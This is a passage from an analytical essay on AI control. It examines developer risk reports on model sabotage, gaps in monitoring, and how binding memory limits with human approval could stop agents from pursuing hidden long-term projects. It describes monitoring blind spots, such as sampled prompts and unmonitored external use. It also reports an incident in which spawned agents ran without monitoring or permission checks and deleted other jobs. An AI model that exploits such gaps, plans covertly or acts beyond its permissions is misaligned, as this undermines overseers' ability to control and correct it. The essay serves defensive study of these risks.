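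Developers do not seem to count on memory limits when they assess the dangers of their own models. In its February report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage an organisation that used it, in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic did not include memory limits among its reasons for that judgement.

Anthropic relied partly on Opus 4.6's limitations. The model was poor at reasoning without writing its thoughts down, so it would have had trouble working out a complicated plan in secret or passing one to other copies in coded messages. Anthropic thought this probably also applied to sessions that use memory. The model was also unreliable on long projects. None of 16 Anthropic staff believed better tools could make it able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and staff said it persistently struggled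 with week-long tasks that involved ordinary ambiguity.

Anthropic also considered whether a harmful goal could spread between sessions. It argued that an agent could reach other sessions only through plain text, such as code and internal messages, which employees or automatic monitors would see. If something troubling reached hundreds of sessions over a few days, it argued, somebody would probably notice. This extends the case for readable memory to a whole company, and it depends on how much of the text anyone checks. The automatic monitor for Claude Code covered a sample of at least 10% of prompts by most of Anthropic's own users. For outside customers, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond the ordinary ways of reporting a problem.

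Other companies have written less about this. Mallen's 2026 review covered documents on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, and found that none discussed misalignment that spreads after release. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview discussed it, and Mallen broadly agreed with its assessment. A key reason the report gave for not worrying was that Mythos Preview was not good enough at making long plans and carrying them out unnoticed. Mallen expects that reason to stop holding soon as models improve, and Anthropic will then need a different argument.

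According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's August report raised the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz goes through the report's eight main claims, none of which is a limit on memory. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and several others concern how likely dangerous behaviour is and whether Anthropic would catch it in time.

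The August report also describes a monitoring failure. Anthropic did not monitor one employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents. Because of old instructions, the new agents ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks, on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other jobs on the same machines, apparently by accident.

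Anthropic's case therefore depends on its models being bad at secret long-term planning and on people or monitors seeing what passes between sessions. The first condition will weaken as models improve, and the incident shows that the second has gaps. A memory limit that stopped long-term projects would be a useful addition, but none of the products has one.

### What a binding limit would require

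By the horizon test, a limit stops a project only if it covers every channel the agent can both write to and read from. Ding and colleagues' account of lasting state is a good checklist because it includes things not usually called memory, such as task lists, permissions, saved logins, shared workspaces and the triggers that start an agent. For the bakery's agent, the limit would have to cover the memory store, the chat history, the shared folder, the text of its scheduled tasks and the mailbox.

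It is difficult to apply a memory limit to everything an agent can read, including its mailbox. Software could hide messages older than 30 days from the agent while leaving them visible to the owner. But if Mill B replies after six weeks, its email will probably quote the original enquiry, and the agent will read what it wrote at the start of the project. The operator does not control the records that outsiders keep, so the limit can be strict only in a closed setting. Elsewhere, it can reduce how much old information reaches the agent.

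Copies would have to inherit the limits of the material they came from. The section on GitHub Copilot gave this rule for expiry dates. A similar rule is necessary for scope, because otherwise an agent could copy a note into a store that more sessions can read. Ding and colleagues include both ideas, under the names "deletion propagation" and "scope non-expansion", among five properties that a system with lasting state should preserve. Suppose a session has loaded n entries, and that A₁ is the set of sessions allowed to read the first, A₂ the set for the second, and so on. Anything the session writes should then be open only to sessions that belong to every set:

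A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

In Claude, anything an ordinary chat wrote after reading the memory of the owner's Staff project would then be closed to Flour, because sessions in Flour are not allowed to read Staff's memory. This would remove the indirect route between projects described in the section on Claude. It would also be clumsy, because if the owner mentioned in the same chat that the bakery would close in August, that would stay out of Flour too.

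People would also need a way to continue the projects they still want. At the end of each period, the software could delete everything except notes a person has approved. Unlike renewable expiry, where the agent's own use restarts the clock, this would require a person's decision. Suppose the flour search begins on 1 March with a 30-day limit. On 31 March the owner reads a page listing the quotes so far, crosses out a firm she dislikes and approves the rest until 30 April. If she has forgotten about the search and approves nothing, the next session starts without the agent's notes.

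Her approval is meaningful only if the note is short and complete. At five minutes a month, reviewing the note for the flour search would take her an hour a year, while a firm with 200 such agents would need nearly 17 hours a month. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend matching the checks on an agent's actions to the risk, with automatic approval for minor actions, human confirmation for more serious ones and independent verification for the most dangerous. The same could apply to memory. Preferences that the user typed herself could carry over automatically, plans and progress could need her approval, and a second person could check saved logins and authority to spend. Anything the agent wrote would have to stay out of the automatic category, or it could bypass the limit.

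The software, not the model, would have to enforce these rules. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly want the model to propose actions and something outside it to authorise them.

Limiting an agent's memory to a one-page note might reduce performance only modestly on ordinary coding tasks, judging by GitHub's comparison of Copilot with and without memory. The loss would be greater on a project that lasted for months, because the note would leave out most of the failed attempts and the agent would repeat some of them. Some of the protection would probably weaken over time, since someone who approves much the same page for the twelfth time may no longer be reading it.

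Competition would also discourage such a limit. Herd and Mallen both expect developers to give agents more memory because it makes them more useful, and a company whose assistant forgot everything each month would have trouble competing with one whose assistant remembered. The limit therefore seems more realistic for a few sensitive uses, such as agents that make payments or agents that AI companies run on their own systems. Mallen worries most about these internal agents, but they do much of their work in shared code repositories, where an expiry date is hardest to apply.
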